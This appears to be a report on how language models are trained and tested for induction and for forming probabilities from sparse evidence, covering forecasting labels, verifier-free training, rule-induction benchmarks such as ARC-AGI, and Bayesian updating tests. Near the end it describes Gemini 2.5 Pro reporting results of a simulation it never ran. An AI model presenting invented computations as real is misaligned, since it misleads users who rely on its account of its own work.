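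Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used such prices as labels for the 512 busiest yes-or-no questions on the prediction market Polymarket. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the prices better than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an average cross-entropy (a penalty for differing from the prices) of 0.42 against 0.62. Because the evaluation also used market prices, this result shows only that the small model had learned to imitate the market. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that it is difficult to surpass market predictions by training a model only on them. Prices are also unavailable for questions that no market covers, such as those about a tennis club's newest member.

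### Asking a stronger model

A strong model can label thousands of questions in the time a person takes to label a few, but the model trained on those labels may learn the strong model's mistakes. The obvious remedy is to ask many models and average their answers.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested this on three ChaosNLI tasks. They had 32 models choose a label for every item and compared the models' votes with the human distribution. On the three tasks, the panel came about as close to that distribution as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would have. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth no more than about four people.

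Averaging the models' judgments removes only some of the error because the models often make the same mistakes. If 32 judges erred independently, averaging would leave about 3% of the variation in their errors, but in these tests it left between 34% and 44%. Choosing models that differ from one another improved smaller panels, so this figure may depend on which models are used. The tests also used human votes as the standard, and these record only disagreement, so the result doesn't show directly how well models would estimate the chance of an event.

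A model that is good at mathematics is not necessarily a good teacher of induction. Zhang and colleagues also tried using Gemini's answers as labels. On their scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates were further from the computed posteriors than those of an open model with 8 billion parameters.

### Waiting for the outcome

Real outcomes don't depend on anyone's judgement, but a single outcome provides very little evidence about how probable the event was. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an event had a probability of 0.6 or 0.7, and considers both equally plausible beforehand. If the event happens, the probability that 0.7 was right rises from 50% to 54%. If the event doesn't happen, that probability falls to 43%.

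Telling the two apart would take many repetitions of the same event. A conventional test allows a 5% chance of rejecting 0.6 when it is true, and requires an 80% chance of rejecting it when the truth is 0.7. The number of repetitions is

*n* = [(1.96√(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84√(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 181

The square roots measure how much a single outcome varies under each hypothesis, and the denominator is the gap between the hypotheses. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and set the two error rates. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of repetitions needed, so telling 0.6 from 0.65 takes about 740, but most questions that people care about concern events that happen only once.

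Training can still work, because it doesn't have to establish the probability of any one event. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and compare the Brier scores, where lower is better, for stating 0.7 and 0.6. Stating 0.7 scores better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't. On average, stating 0.7 is better by 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01. On any question with true probability *p*, stating *q* instead of *p* raises the expected score by (*q* − *p*)². Over thousands of different questions, the luck mostly cancels out, and the forecaster whose probabilities are closer to the true ones gets the better score.

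The cancelling takes many questions. On a single question, the standard deviation of the difference between those two scores is 0.09, nine times the average advantage. Over 100 independent questions, the typical error in the average difference is still about as large as the advantage. Reducing that error to about a tenth of the advantage takes 10,000 questions. The questions also need to have enough in common that what a model learns from one carries over to others. Lee and colleagues give the example of US presidential elections, which happen every four years and differ each time.

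Levy tested how much randomness in outcomes hurts training, using grade-school math problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model received rewards for getting close to the true answer. For a second copy, Levy replaced each answer with a random label of 0 or 100, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100. A problem with the answer 30 thus had a 30% chance of being labeled 100 and was otherwise labeled 0. A third copy received rewards only for writing its answer in the right format.

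After 512 examples, the copy with true answers solved about 75% of the problems. The copy with random outcomes averaged 65%, slightly below the 67.5% of the copy that had learned only the format. In one run with lucky draws, the random-outcome copy did nearly as well as the one with true answers. This suggests that in a short run, single outcomes can be worse than no labels. But in October 2026 Levy added a note that the experiments used GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which is now known to harm calibration, and that this weakens the results on outcomes. A longer run without the division might have gone better.

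Lee and colleagues warn that a model that sees the same questions too many times may drift towards predictions near 0% or 100%. These predictions score best when the model has memorised the outcome, but they teach it nothing about weighing evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises what happened.

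Timing also makes labels hard to obtain. A question about next year's election has no label until next year. Past events already have labels, but a model may have read about them during its first stage of training and can then recall the answer without reasoning. Restricting the questions to events after the model's training data ends leaves a short and possibly unusual period. A model that practises on economic forecasts from a boom may do badly in a recession. An older model would have more usable questions, but it would be weaker. Many inductive questions also never resolve. One is the value of *p*, since the club will only record whether the newcomer wins on Saturday.

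Whether an outcome or a market price is the better label depends on how many similar events there are. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the market is consistently off by 0.1. The price then has a squared error of 0.01, while a single outcome has an average squared error of 0.21. Averaging the outcomes of *N* similar events reduces this to 0.21/*N*, which is below 0.01 when there are more than 21 events. Lee and colleagues reach the same general conclusion and suggest using prices where similar events are rare, outcomes where they are common, and sometimes both. Some models have been trained on outcomes, including the one in *Future-as-Label* (2026).

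### Training without a verifier

Several recent methods train reasoning on tasks that no program can check, but most were designed to get good answers out of a model rather than the well-judged probabilities that induction needs.

One approach is to learn from experts' answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a single language model in two roles. The writer reasons and answers, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks which one is the expert's or declares a tie. Training rewards the writer when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and rewards the critic for identifying the expert's answer correctly. The method nearly matched RLVR on a number puzzle and beat the other methods without verifiers by 19 percentage points in poetry writing.

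This method trains the model to answer like the experts. If the experts state sensible probabilities, the model may learn to do so too, but it will also learn their biases. The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, whether or not the expert's probability of 0.67 was better than the writer's 0.54.

Cai and colleagues describe a different method, in which a strong model writes a rubric (a list of criteria) for each task and a judge model scores answers against it. A rubric could well include "says that four matches are weak evidence", which would reward appropriate caution. But to reward 0.67 over 0.9, the rubric's writer or the judge must already know roughly what the probability should be, so a rubric can't provide a target for uncertainty that neither of them has.

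Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, need only questions and reference answers. Their method rewards a chain of reasoning for raising the probability that the model gives to the reference answer. They compare several formulas for this reward, and the choice matters a great deal for uncertain beliefs. Take questions whose reference answer is A 70% of the time and B otherwise, and let *c* be the model's probability for A:

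- If the reward is the probability of the reference answer, its average is 0.3 + 0.4*c*, just as with a right-or-wrong reward, so the model should again become certain.
- If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, the average is 0.7 log *c* + 0.3 log(1 − *c*). This is highest when *c* is 0.7.

The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, so it does supply a target for uncertainty. It gets that target from the same place as outcome training, by averaging over many questions with one answer each. (The full method also clips and rescales the rewards, which could shift the optimum. And when the reference answer is a paragraph, its probability depends on the wording as well as on the claim.)

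Other methods use no reference answers and reward the model according to its own behaviour. *SARL* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reviews several. One treats the model's most common answer as correct. If the model answers A 70% of the time, only A is rewarded, so training pushes the model towards always answering A. The same would happen at 51%. Another method directly rewards low entropy, which means concentrating probability on few answers. Both methods make the model more certain whether or not the certainty is justified, which for an inductive question is worse than having no target.

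SARL rewards the structure of the reasoning. It sorts the steps of a chain into groups of similar steps, links the groups that follow one another, and gives a higher reward when neighbouring groups are densely connected and the paths between groups are short. On four mathematics benchmarks, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average from 64.5 to 72.2, slightly above the 71.7 the model reached when trained with correct answers. But the reward ignores the conclusion, so the same chain of reasoning would earn the same reward whether it ended in 0.67 or 0.99.

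Comparing a model's answers with each other can reveal some errors without labels. If the model gives a newcomer a 70% chance of winning the next match and a 50% chance of losing it, in a sport without draws, at least one figure is wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest rewarding consistency as a supplement to other signals. It can't replace them, because it would reward answers of 67% and 33% the same as answers of 99% and 1%.

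## How well do models infer hidden rules from a few examples?

The claim that models are weak at induction is easiest to check for rule induction, but the results vary enormously. Models improved a great deal during 2026, so scores from 2025 may be outdated. Tests also differ in whether they accept any rule that fits the examples or only the simplest one.

### Four games with hidden rules

The result that best fits the hypothesis comes from *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed eight models records of play from altered versions of chess, Texas Hold'em poker, blackjack and a dice game, and asked the models to state the rules. Each game mixed ordinary rules with special ones that the researchers had invented.

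In chess, each record had eight kinds of piece, four with ordinary rules and four with special ones. An ordinary rule might let a piece move any number of squares diagonally. The first special rule let a piece move any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. Each piece appeared at least three times, so the model could infer the piece's rule from a few moves.

Most models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right. On the first special chess rule, models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored between 55% and 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. Jin and colleagues found that the reasoning models also scored lower on special rules in the other three games.

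This is weaker evidence that reasoning training damages induction than it looks, because the two groups of models weren't matched. Two of the four reasoning models, QwQ and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, have 32 billion parameters each, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. The larger model might do better at chess puzzles whatever its training. A third reasoning model, Grok-3-Mini, is also a small member of its family. Size is a less obvious explanation for the results of the fourth, OpenAI's o3, but OpenAI hasn't published its size or said exactly how its training differed from GPT-4o's.

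The grading was also rough. GPT-4o voted three times on whether each answer matched the true rule, although it was also one of the eight models being tested. In one published example from blackjack, the true rule was that a pair of different suits loses automatically, and a model answered that any pair loses. GPT-4o marked this wrong because it left out the suits. In a single deck, two cards of the same rank always have different suits, so the two rules give the same result for every hand.

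Some of the evidence was also ambiguous. Under the first special rule, a piece that moves one square sideways and then two up lands where a knight would, and a piece that starts by moving vertically ends up in the same column, like a rook. After seeing only a few such moves, a sensible reasoner might consider two or three rules possible. The prompt told models to state only the best rule and omit words like "perhaps", so the scores measure the quality of a single guess.

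### Why more reasoning might add error

Jin and colleagues explain their result with a simple model of reasoning, in which a chain of reasoning repeatedly corrects a guess. At each step the model poses a sub-question, answers it, and moves its guess some of the way towards what the answer suggests. If *e*ₖ is the gap between the guess and the truth after step *k*, then

*e*ₖ = (1 − *γα*)*e*ₖ₋₁ − *γε*

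Here *α* measures how well the sub-question is aimed, where 1 is perfect, 0 is irrelevant, and a negative value is misleading. The random error in the answer is *ε*, and *γ* is how far the model moves its guess in response. A good sub-question shrinks the old error, but every answer adds noise. With a misleading sub-question, 1 − *γα* is greater than 1, so the old error grows.

If *γ* is 0.5, *α* is 1 and the noise has variance 1, each step halves the old error and adds half of the new noise. The expected squared error therefore becomes a quarter of its previous value plus 0.25. Starting from 1, it falls to 0.50, then 0.38, then 0.34.

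Jin and colleagues argue that the expected error must eventually rise as reasoning gets longer. Early steps correct the first guess, but later ones mostly add noise, so the best length is somewhere in between. On this account, the reasoning models did badly partly because they reasoned for too long.

The equation doesn't imply this when all the steps are equally good. Each step shrinks the noise left by earlier steps as well as the original error, so the noise levels off instead of piling up. If the starting squared error is *b*, the level it approaches is *C*, and *ρ* stands for 1 − *γα*, then the expected squared error after *N* steps is

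*C* + (*b* − *C*)*ρ*²ᴺ

The squared error falls with every step if *b* is above *C* and rises with every step if *b* is below it. In our example, *C* is 0.33. A model that starts with a squared error of 1 improves with every step, but very little after the first few. A model that starts with a squared error of 0.1 does best by not reasoning at all, because one step would raise the error to 0.28.

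A best length does exist if later steps are worse than earlier ones. Suppose the model runs out of useful sub-questions after three steps, so *α* drops to 0. Each further step then adds 0.25 to the error, taking it from 0.34 to 0.59 and then 0.84, so the model should stop at three. This drop in reasoning quality is plausible for a puzzle with only a few moves per piece, where there isn't much to discover after the first comparisons. But it is an assumption that the equation can't test.

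The researchers also had two people read the failed chains of three reasoning models and sort the mistakes. Depending on the game and the model, between 79% and 95% of the failures came from answering a sub-question badly, rather than from posing a bad one or stopping at the wrong time. The most common mistake was what the researchers call "math overuse", such as doing arithmetic on card suits or chess pieces. It accounted for 40% to 61% of all failures.

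It was reasonable for the models to look for arithmetic, since several of the hidden rules were arithmetical (in the dice game, a roll whose total was prime beat everything else). The tally also covers only reasoning models, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o made the same mistakes less often. We therefore can't conclude that the mistakes are a habit left over from training on mathematics exercises.

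Some of the weakness disappeared without retraining. Jin and colleagues gave the reasoning models a template for breaking up the task, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Together these changes raised accuracy on three special rules in chess and dice by 20 to 40%, and in most games the reasoning models then outscored the general ones. The worked examples may have hinted at what kind of rule to look for, but given how much the models improved, they were evidently capable of more than their first scores showed.

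### Explaining the facts and explaining them simply

Sun and Saparov didn't need a language model to mark the answers in INABHYD, their benchmark of invented worlds, which has over 2,000 questions. A program writes the puzzles in four steps:

1. It builds a tree of concepts with made-up names, in which each lower concept is a kind of the one above. It then gives the concepts members and properties.
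2. It hides some of the facts.
3. It generates about three observations for each hidden fact.
4. It turns everything into English, and GPT-4o rewrites the result to sound more natural.

In one small puzzle, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, and Jerry is a dalpist of no particular kind. All three are rainy, a property the program picked at random. The hidden fact is that dalpists are rainy.

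A model could also answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. This answer is weakly correct because it explains every observation, but it uses three hypotheses where one would do. Repeating the three observations is also weakly correct, and it resembles the label-copying that Helff and colleagues found in the train puzzles.

To distinguish good explanations from bloated ones, Sun and Saparov count how often each hypothesis serves as a premise when someone derives the observations step by step:

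quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis / average uses per hidden fact

An answer scores zero if it leaves any observation unexplained. In the dalpist puzzle, the hidden fact is used three times and each repeated observation is used once, so an answer that repeats the observations scores 0.33.

Sun and Saparov work through a larger case with three hidden facts: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. Each has three uses. Suppose a model finds the first two but replaces the third with "all rats are mammals", which has two uses, and "all squirrels are mammals", which has one. It also adds "all cats are hairy", which has one use and isn't needed. The answer has five hypotheses and ten uses in total, an average of 2 per hypothesis. The hidden facts average 3, so the quality is 2/3, or 0.67.

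The measure agrees fairly well with human preferences. Three people with graduate degrees chose the best of three explanations for each of 100 questions, and the majority's choice had the highest quality score 79% of the time. Picking at random would have matched the majority's choice 33% of the time, and a rule based on length 51%.

However, a careful person should not always believe the simplest explanation. Nobody in the dalpist puzzle has observed a gergit, so the conclusion that all dalpists are rainy goes beyond the evidence. It is the right conclusion here because the program generates a hidden general fact and then selects observations that point to it. Someone studying real animals might reasonably want to see a gergit first.

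The models did well on the smallest trees, scoring above 80% on both weak and strong accuracy when a puzzle had one hidden fact and a tree of height 1. Puzzles with several hidden facts got harder quickly as the trees grew. The table gives the average size of these puzzles and how the models did without worked examples.

| Tree height | Facts given | Observations | Hidden facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
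| 1 | 9 | 10 | 3.0 | Above 80% |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 3.5 | Below 50%, except GPT-4o |
| 3 | 26 | 15 | 4.6 | Lower than at height 2 |
| 4 | 47 | 20 | 6.6 | Weak at least 20%, strong very low |

The drop between heights 1 and 2 is surprising because the number of hidden facts barely changes. Sun and Saparov think the difficulty comes from having to find several hypotheses at once while keeping track of the tree. Abduction was easier than induction for some models. At height 4, with one hidden fact, Gemma-3-27B gave a workable explanation nearly half the time when inferring what kind of thing an individual was, but only about 10% of the time when inferring that one concept was a kind of another.

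The paper's 2026 revision includes two strong reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5.4. Both beat Llama-3-70B, an open model from 2024, on weak accuracy, strong accuracy and quality. The chess result would lead us to expect the opposite, although these models aren't matched either. On the smaller trees, the models' weak accuracy often came close to 100%, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew. So even the better models often explained everything they had seen but missed the simplest explanation.

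Some wrong answers were logical errors, such as "all mammals are cats" instead of "all cats are mammals". Others contained invented names, repeated an observation, or added hypotheses that the rest of the answer already covered.

Fine-tuning on similar puzzles helped a little. Sun and Saparov trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on puzzles with the hidden facts as labels, then tested it on new ones. Strong accuracy rose by 11 points at height 1 but only 1.5 points at height 4, where the puzzles were hardest and the model had the most to learn. They made only one pass through the training data, so a longer run with a larger model might have achieved much more.

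### When a program applies the rule

In both of these tests the model has to state the rule. In many others it gives only the next answer, so a mistake could come from either finding the rule or applying it. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) separated these steps in *Inductive or Deductive?* by having the model write its rule as a Python function, which a computer then ran on new cases.

One of their tasks was addition in an unknown base. The example 76 + 76 = 174 is wrong in ordinary arithmetic but correct in base 8. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on new sums in three conditions.

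| Condition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the base, does the sum itself | 60% | 70% | 100% | 55% | 82% |
| Sees eight examples, does the sum itself | 26% | 27% | 55% | 26% | 43% |
| Sees eight examples, writes a program | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row shows that GPT-4 could find the base every time but had trouble with the arithmetic, so the middle row alone would wrongly suggest that it was bad at induction. GPT-4 also scored 100% with programs or written rules on the other tasks, which involved unusual word orders, altered compass directions and ciphers. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models find deduction harder than induction.

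That conclusion goes too far. GPT-4 had a computer to help it in the bottom row but not in the top row. If the researchers had told it the base and also let it write a program, it would probably have got everything right in the top row too. One of the deductive tasks was also unclear. GPT-4 had to give the coordinates of furniture in a room, and scored 12% even with the ordinary compass directions. The question left out the fact that the furniture stood against the walls. After eight examples that made this obvious, the score rose to 100%.

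The inductive tasks were also fairly easy. Cheng and colleagues chose tasks in which only one rule fits the examples, and in the arithmetic prompt they told the model that it had to find the base. They point out that a model couldn't be expected to recover a quadratic curve from two points, because infinitely many pass through them. Not every model did well, even so. Claude 3 Sonnet got 71% of the base-8 sums right when it was given the base, but 0% when it had to work out the base and write a program.

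One lesson of the experiment still holds: tests that mark only the final answer can make a model look bad at induction when it is really bad at long calculations. This matters less now that models routinely write and run code. The best systems of 2026 infer the rule and leave the calculation to code.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles in 2026

The best-known tests of rule induction are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which the ARC Prize Foundation maintains. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the transformation that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks need no specialist knowledge. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

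That report gives 24% as the best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of the 2026 contest, which came out on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private tasks, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. The systems had to run offline, so none could query a leading company's model.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one contest system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents separately use an open model to write candidate rules as programs and test them on the examples, so the model can discard any that fail. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the outputs.

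ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. The player has to find out by experimenting what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all of the games, based on the foundation's tests (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

At first, models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which reports these scores, examined 160 replays along with the models' reasoning. It found that the models sometimes abandoned a correct hypothesis or kept a wrong one. They often understood what one action did but built a false theory of the whole game around it.

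By September 2026, models were doing much better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

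| Date | Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best contest entry | 24% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best contest entry | 91.25% |
| Spring 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider adapter | 100% |

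A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes the near-perfect result to the adapter.

This is an odd way to divide the credit, at least for a question about induction. The adapter lets the model remember how it reached its current beliefs, as a person playing the game would, but doesn't tell it any rules. Forgetting had already caused some of the earlier failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With those settings, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no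 leading model had passed the first level with the official harness. Even the lower of GPT-6 Astra's two scores is more than a hundred times GPT-5.5's score from a few months earlier.

GPT-6 Astra's results are also evidence against a general rule that reasoning hurts induction. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, and it needed fewer actions to solve the games. With the adapter, its score was already above 98% at medium effort, so raising the effort to the maximum made almost no difference. Jin and colleagues may well have been right that reasoning hurt induction in the models of early 2025.

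One reason may be that these systems check their guesses. In Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 system, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, agents test a hypothesis with a short run of actions and keep files of confirmed and rejected rules. Retrodict, an agent listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, must show that a proposed rule reproduces everything recorded so far before it makes another move. In the error equation, a failed check is a well-chosen sub-question with a reliable answer. The chess puzzles allowed no new experiments, and the prompt required one rule based on the existing record.

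ARC-AGI somewhat overstates how good models are at induction in general, because its tasks make it easier to choose between possible rules. In ARC-AGI-3, a player who can't decide between two rules can try an action that would distinguish them. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't allow this, but the puzzle-setter intends one transformation and supplies examples that point to it. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the model is impressive but calls the robustness of its symbolic models the key question, and suspects that it performs best where answers are verifiable. Games with a definite win are among the most verifiable tasks.

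The best models are no longer weak at rule induction. When a puzzle has one intended rule and they can test their guesses, they match or beat most people. But when the evidence is fixed and several explanations fit it, models still often choose one with more parts than it needs. INABHYD is the best evidence for this, but the newest model it covers is GPT-5.4, and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much can change in six months.

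## How well do models form beliefs from sparse evidence?

To estimate the tennis newcomer's chance of winning, we had to choose a prior and then update it on four results. A model can go wrong at either step, and most laboratory tests isolate one of them. Models have done badly on several of these tests. Yet in 2026, AI forecasting systems, which need both skills, performed about as well as professional human forecasters.

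### What a model's prior is worth

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) built the *OpenEstimate* benchmark from 178 statistics like the average weight of American adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. Probably nobody has published that figure, but someone who knows roughly what adults weigh, and that diabetes tends to go with higher weight, can make a sensible estimate. The correct answers are averages calculated from a US health survey, a company finance database and a set of job postings. Most are restricted to records that meet one to three randomly chosen conditions, such as having diabetes. Each condition had to shift the average by at least 5%, so that a model couldn't do well by ignoring the conditions.

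The model answers with a distribution, choosing a type (normal, lognormal or beta) and giving the parameters, for example a normal distribution with a mean of 88 kg and a standard deviation of 4 kg. According to the prompt, the spread should represent uncertainty about the average, not the variation between individuals.

Renda and colleagues then compare the model's error with that of a statistician who has no prior opinion and draws a few random records from the same group. If weights in the group have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average weight of five people is typically about 7 kg off the group's average, so a prior "worth five samples" is also off by about 7 kg. With twenty people, the typical error would be 3.6 kg.

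The headline figure of five covers very different cases. The table shows how often o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, gave an estimate closer to the truth than the statistician's.

| Records drawn | Job postings | Company finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

o4-mini's prior was as useful as nearly twenty records on health, but less useful than five on job postings. The finance column hardly changes, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, so even an average of thirty records depends heavily on whether it includes one of them. Average errors were also less favorable than these win rates, since a model can be closer most of the time and still make some very large errors.

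A prior this rough is still useful. Renda and colleagues found that combining o4-mini's prior with five records beat using the five records alone about 70% of the time in all three domains. In the health domain, the advantage disappeared by thirty records.

It is just as important that a model knows how rough its prior is. A Beta(10, 10) prior for the tennis player is as narrow as a uniform prior updated on nine wins and nine losses, so a model that holds it is claiming to know as much as it would learn from eighteen matches. On company finance, the models were overconfident. Their distributions were narrower than the statistician's but less accurate. Even the best models needed three standard deviations either side of the mean to capture 80% of the true values, while a calibrated normal distribution needs about 1.3. In all three domains, the models also tended to guess too high.

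On health questions, the models gave wider distributions when their estimates were further off, as they should. On finance and job postings, width was an unreliable guide to error, so a user who trusted narrow estimates more would often have been misled. Changing the prompt, temperature or reasoning effort made little difference.

Renda and colleagues tested six models but dropped the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, from the accuracy comparison because it got the units wrong. The prompt warns about one such error: entering 30 where a lognormal distribution needs the logarithm of 30 turns an estimate of $30 into $10 trillion. The two OpenAI reasoning models generally scored best on a proper scoring rule for whole distributions. o4-mini's penalty was 2.42 times that of the five-record statistical baseline on job postings and 1.17 times on health, compared with 3.31 and 1.86 times for GPT-4o. This is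 weak evidence against the view that reasoning training damages priors, though o4-mini dates from April 2025 and none of the models is current.

### Betting against a model

We can check whether a model's beliefs are consistent with each other before asking whether it updates them correctly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) put related questions about future events to three models in separate chats. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not.

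Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the blockade happens, and another pays $1 if it doesn't. By Gemini's probabilities, a fair price is 35 cents for the first and 88 cents for the second. Someone who buys both at those prices spends $1.23, gets back $1, and loses 23 cents whether or not the blockade happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and one can be made against anyone whose probabilities break the basic rules of probability. Gemini also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass on a certain date and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%, although the second can't happen without the first.

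Across 30 such scenarios, the models' inconsistency rate was usually above 50%. When Filbry and colleagues asked the related questions in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google.

The test is strict, because probabilities of 50% and 55% for an event and its opposite count as a failure, just like 35% and 88%. The models' answers also contain some randomness, and a person who answered the two questions a month apart might easily fail too. Within one chat, the model can subtract its first answer from 100%. So the models can evidently apply the rule that the two probabilities must add up to 100%, but they don't give each event a stable probability across separate chats.

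### An update with known odds

Filbry and colleagues tested belief updating with ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds in which the model has to identify a protein from experiments. The names are made up, so the model can't rely on its knowledge of biology. The prompt supplies the prior and all the distributions needed to calculate the posterior.

In one small example, four proteins are equally likely, and an experiment measures a property called the Helix-Torsion Index. The index follows a normal distribution for each protein, and the measured value is −1.466. The density in the table is the height of each protein's curve at that value.

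| Protein | Mean | Variance | Density at −1.466 | Correct posterior | Gemma 4, no reasoning | Gemma 4, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.78 | 0.43 | 0.354 | 0.967 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.357 | 0.033 |
| Thalassogen | 1.23 | 0.21 | about 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cryovitin | −0.12 | 0.02 | about 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The first density is 29 times the second. The proteins started out equally likely, so by Bayes' rule Xylocorein is 29 times as probable as Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 picked the right protein and ruled out the right two, but it underweighted the evidence, making Xylocorein less than twice as probable as Nebulase.

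The full test had eight proteins and six rounds, and the model also chose which experiment to run next. In a companion test, the model guessed an animal in a game of twenty questions. The researchers checked whether each model's beliefs were consistent with each other. For example, its probability for "otter" after ten answers should match what its own probabilities for the individual answers imply. Without reasoning, all five models did poorly on both tests. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would.

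This is the basis for the finding that models generally violate Bayes' rule, and it needs some context. "Without reasoning" means that the model had to output its probabilities immediately, with no room for working. Few people could evaluate a bell curve under those conditions. When three of the models were free to reason, they came close to the exact posterior in the simple protein worlds, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal Bayesian. In twenty questions, it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. The remaining errors in the protein worlds were mainly slips of arithmetic. (The models were also inefficient, often rechecking a correct answer for thousands of tokens.)

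Reasoning wasn't enough for a harder version, in which the properties depend on one another in complicated ways and no formula gives the posterior. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the results of two experiments and tested it under three conditions.

| Protein | True posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, simulation forbidden | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
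| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning only, Gemini correctly identified Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random cases and averages them, as the method to use. It couldn't run a simulation but reported invented results as if it had, including an 85% probability for a protein whose true figure was 26%. When the prompt forbade simulation, Gemini replaced whole distributions with their averages and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance. That mistake is hard to undo because, by Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Once Gemini could run Python, it wrote a program that drew a million cases for each protein, and every probability was within 0.015 of the true value. Gemma 4, by contrast, recognised that it couldn't simulate without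 code and went straight to an approximation.

Tools have therefore solved most of the updating problem for questions of this kind. But ProteinWorld is a deductive task, like getting 0.67 from a uniform prior and four matches, because the prompt supplies the prior and every distribution. The model doesn't have to judge, for example, what adults with diabetes probably weigh, so we should expect models with a lot of practice at mathematics to do well.

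### Beliefs over a conversation

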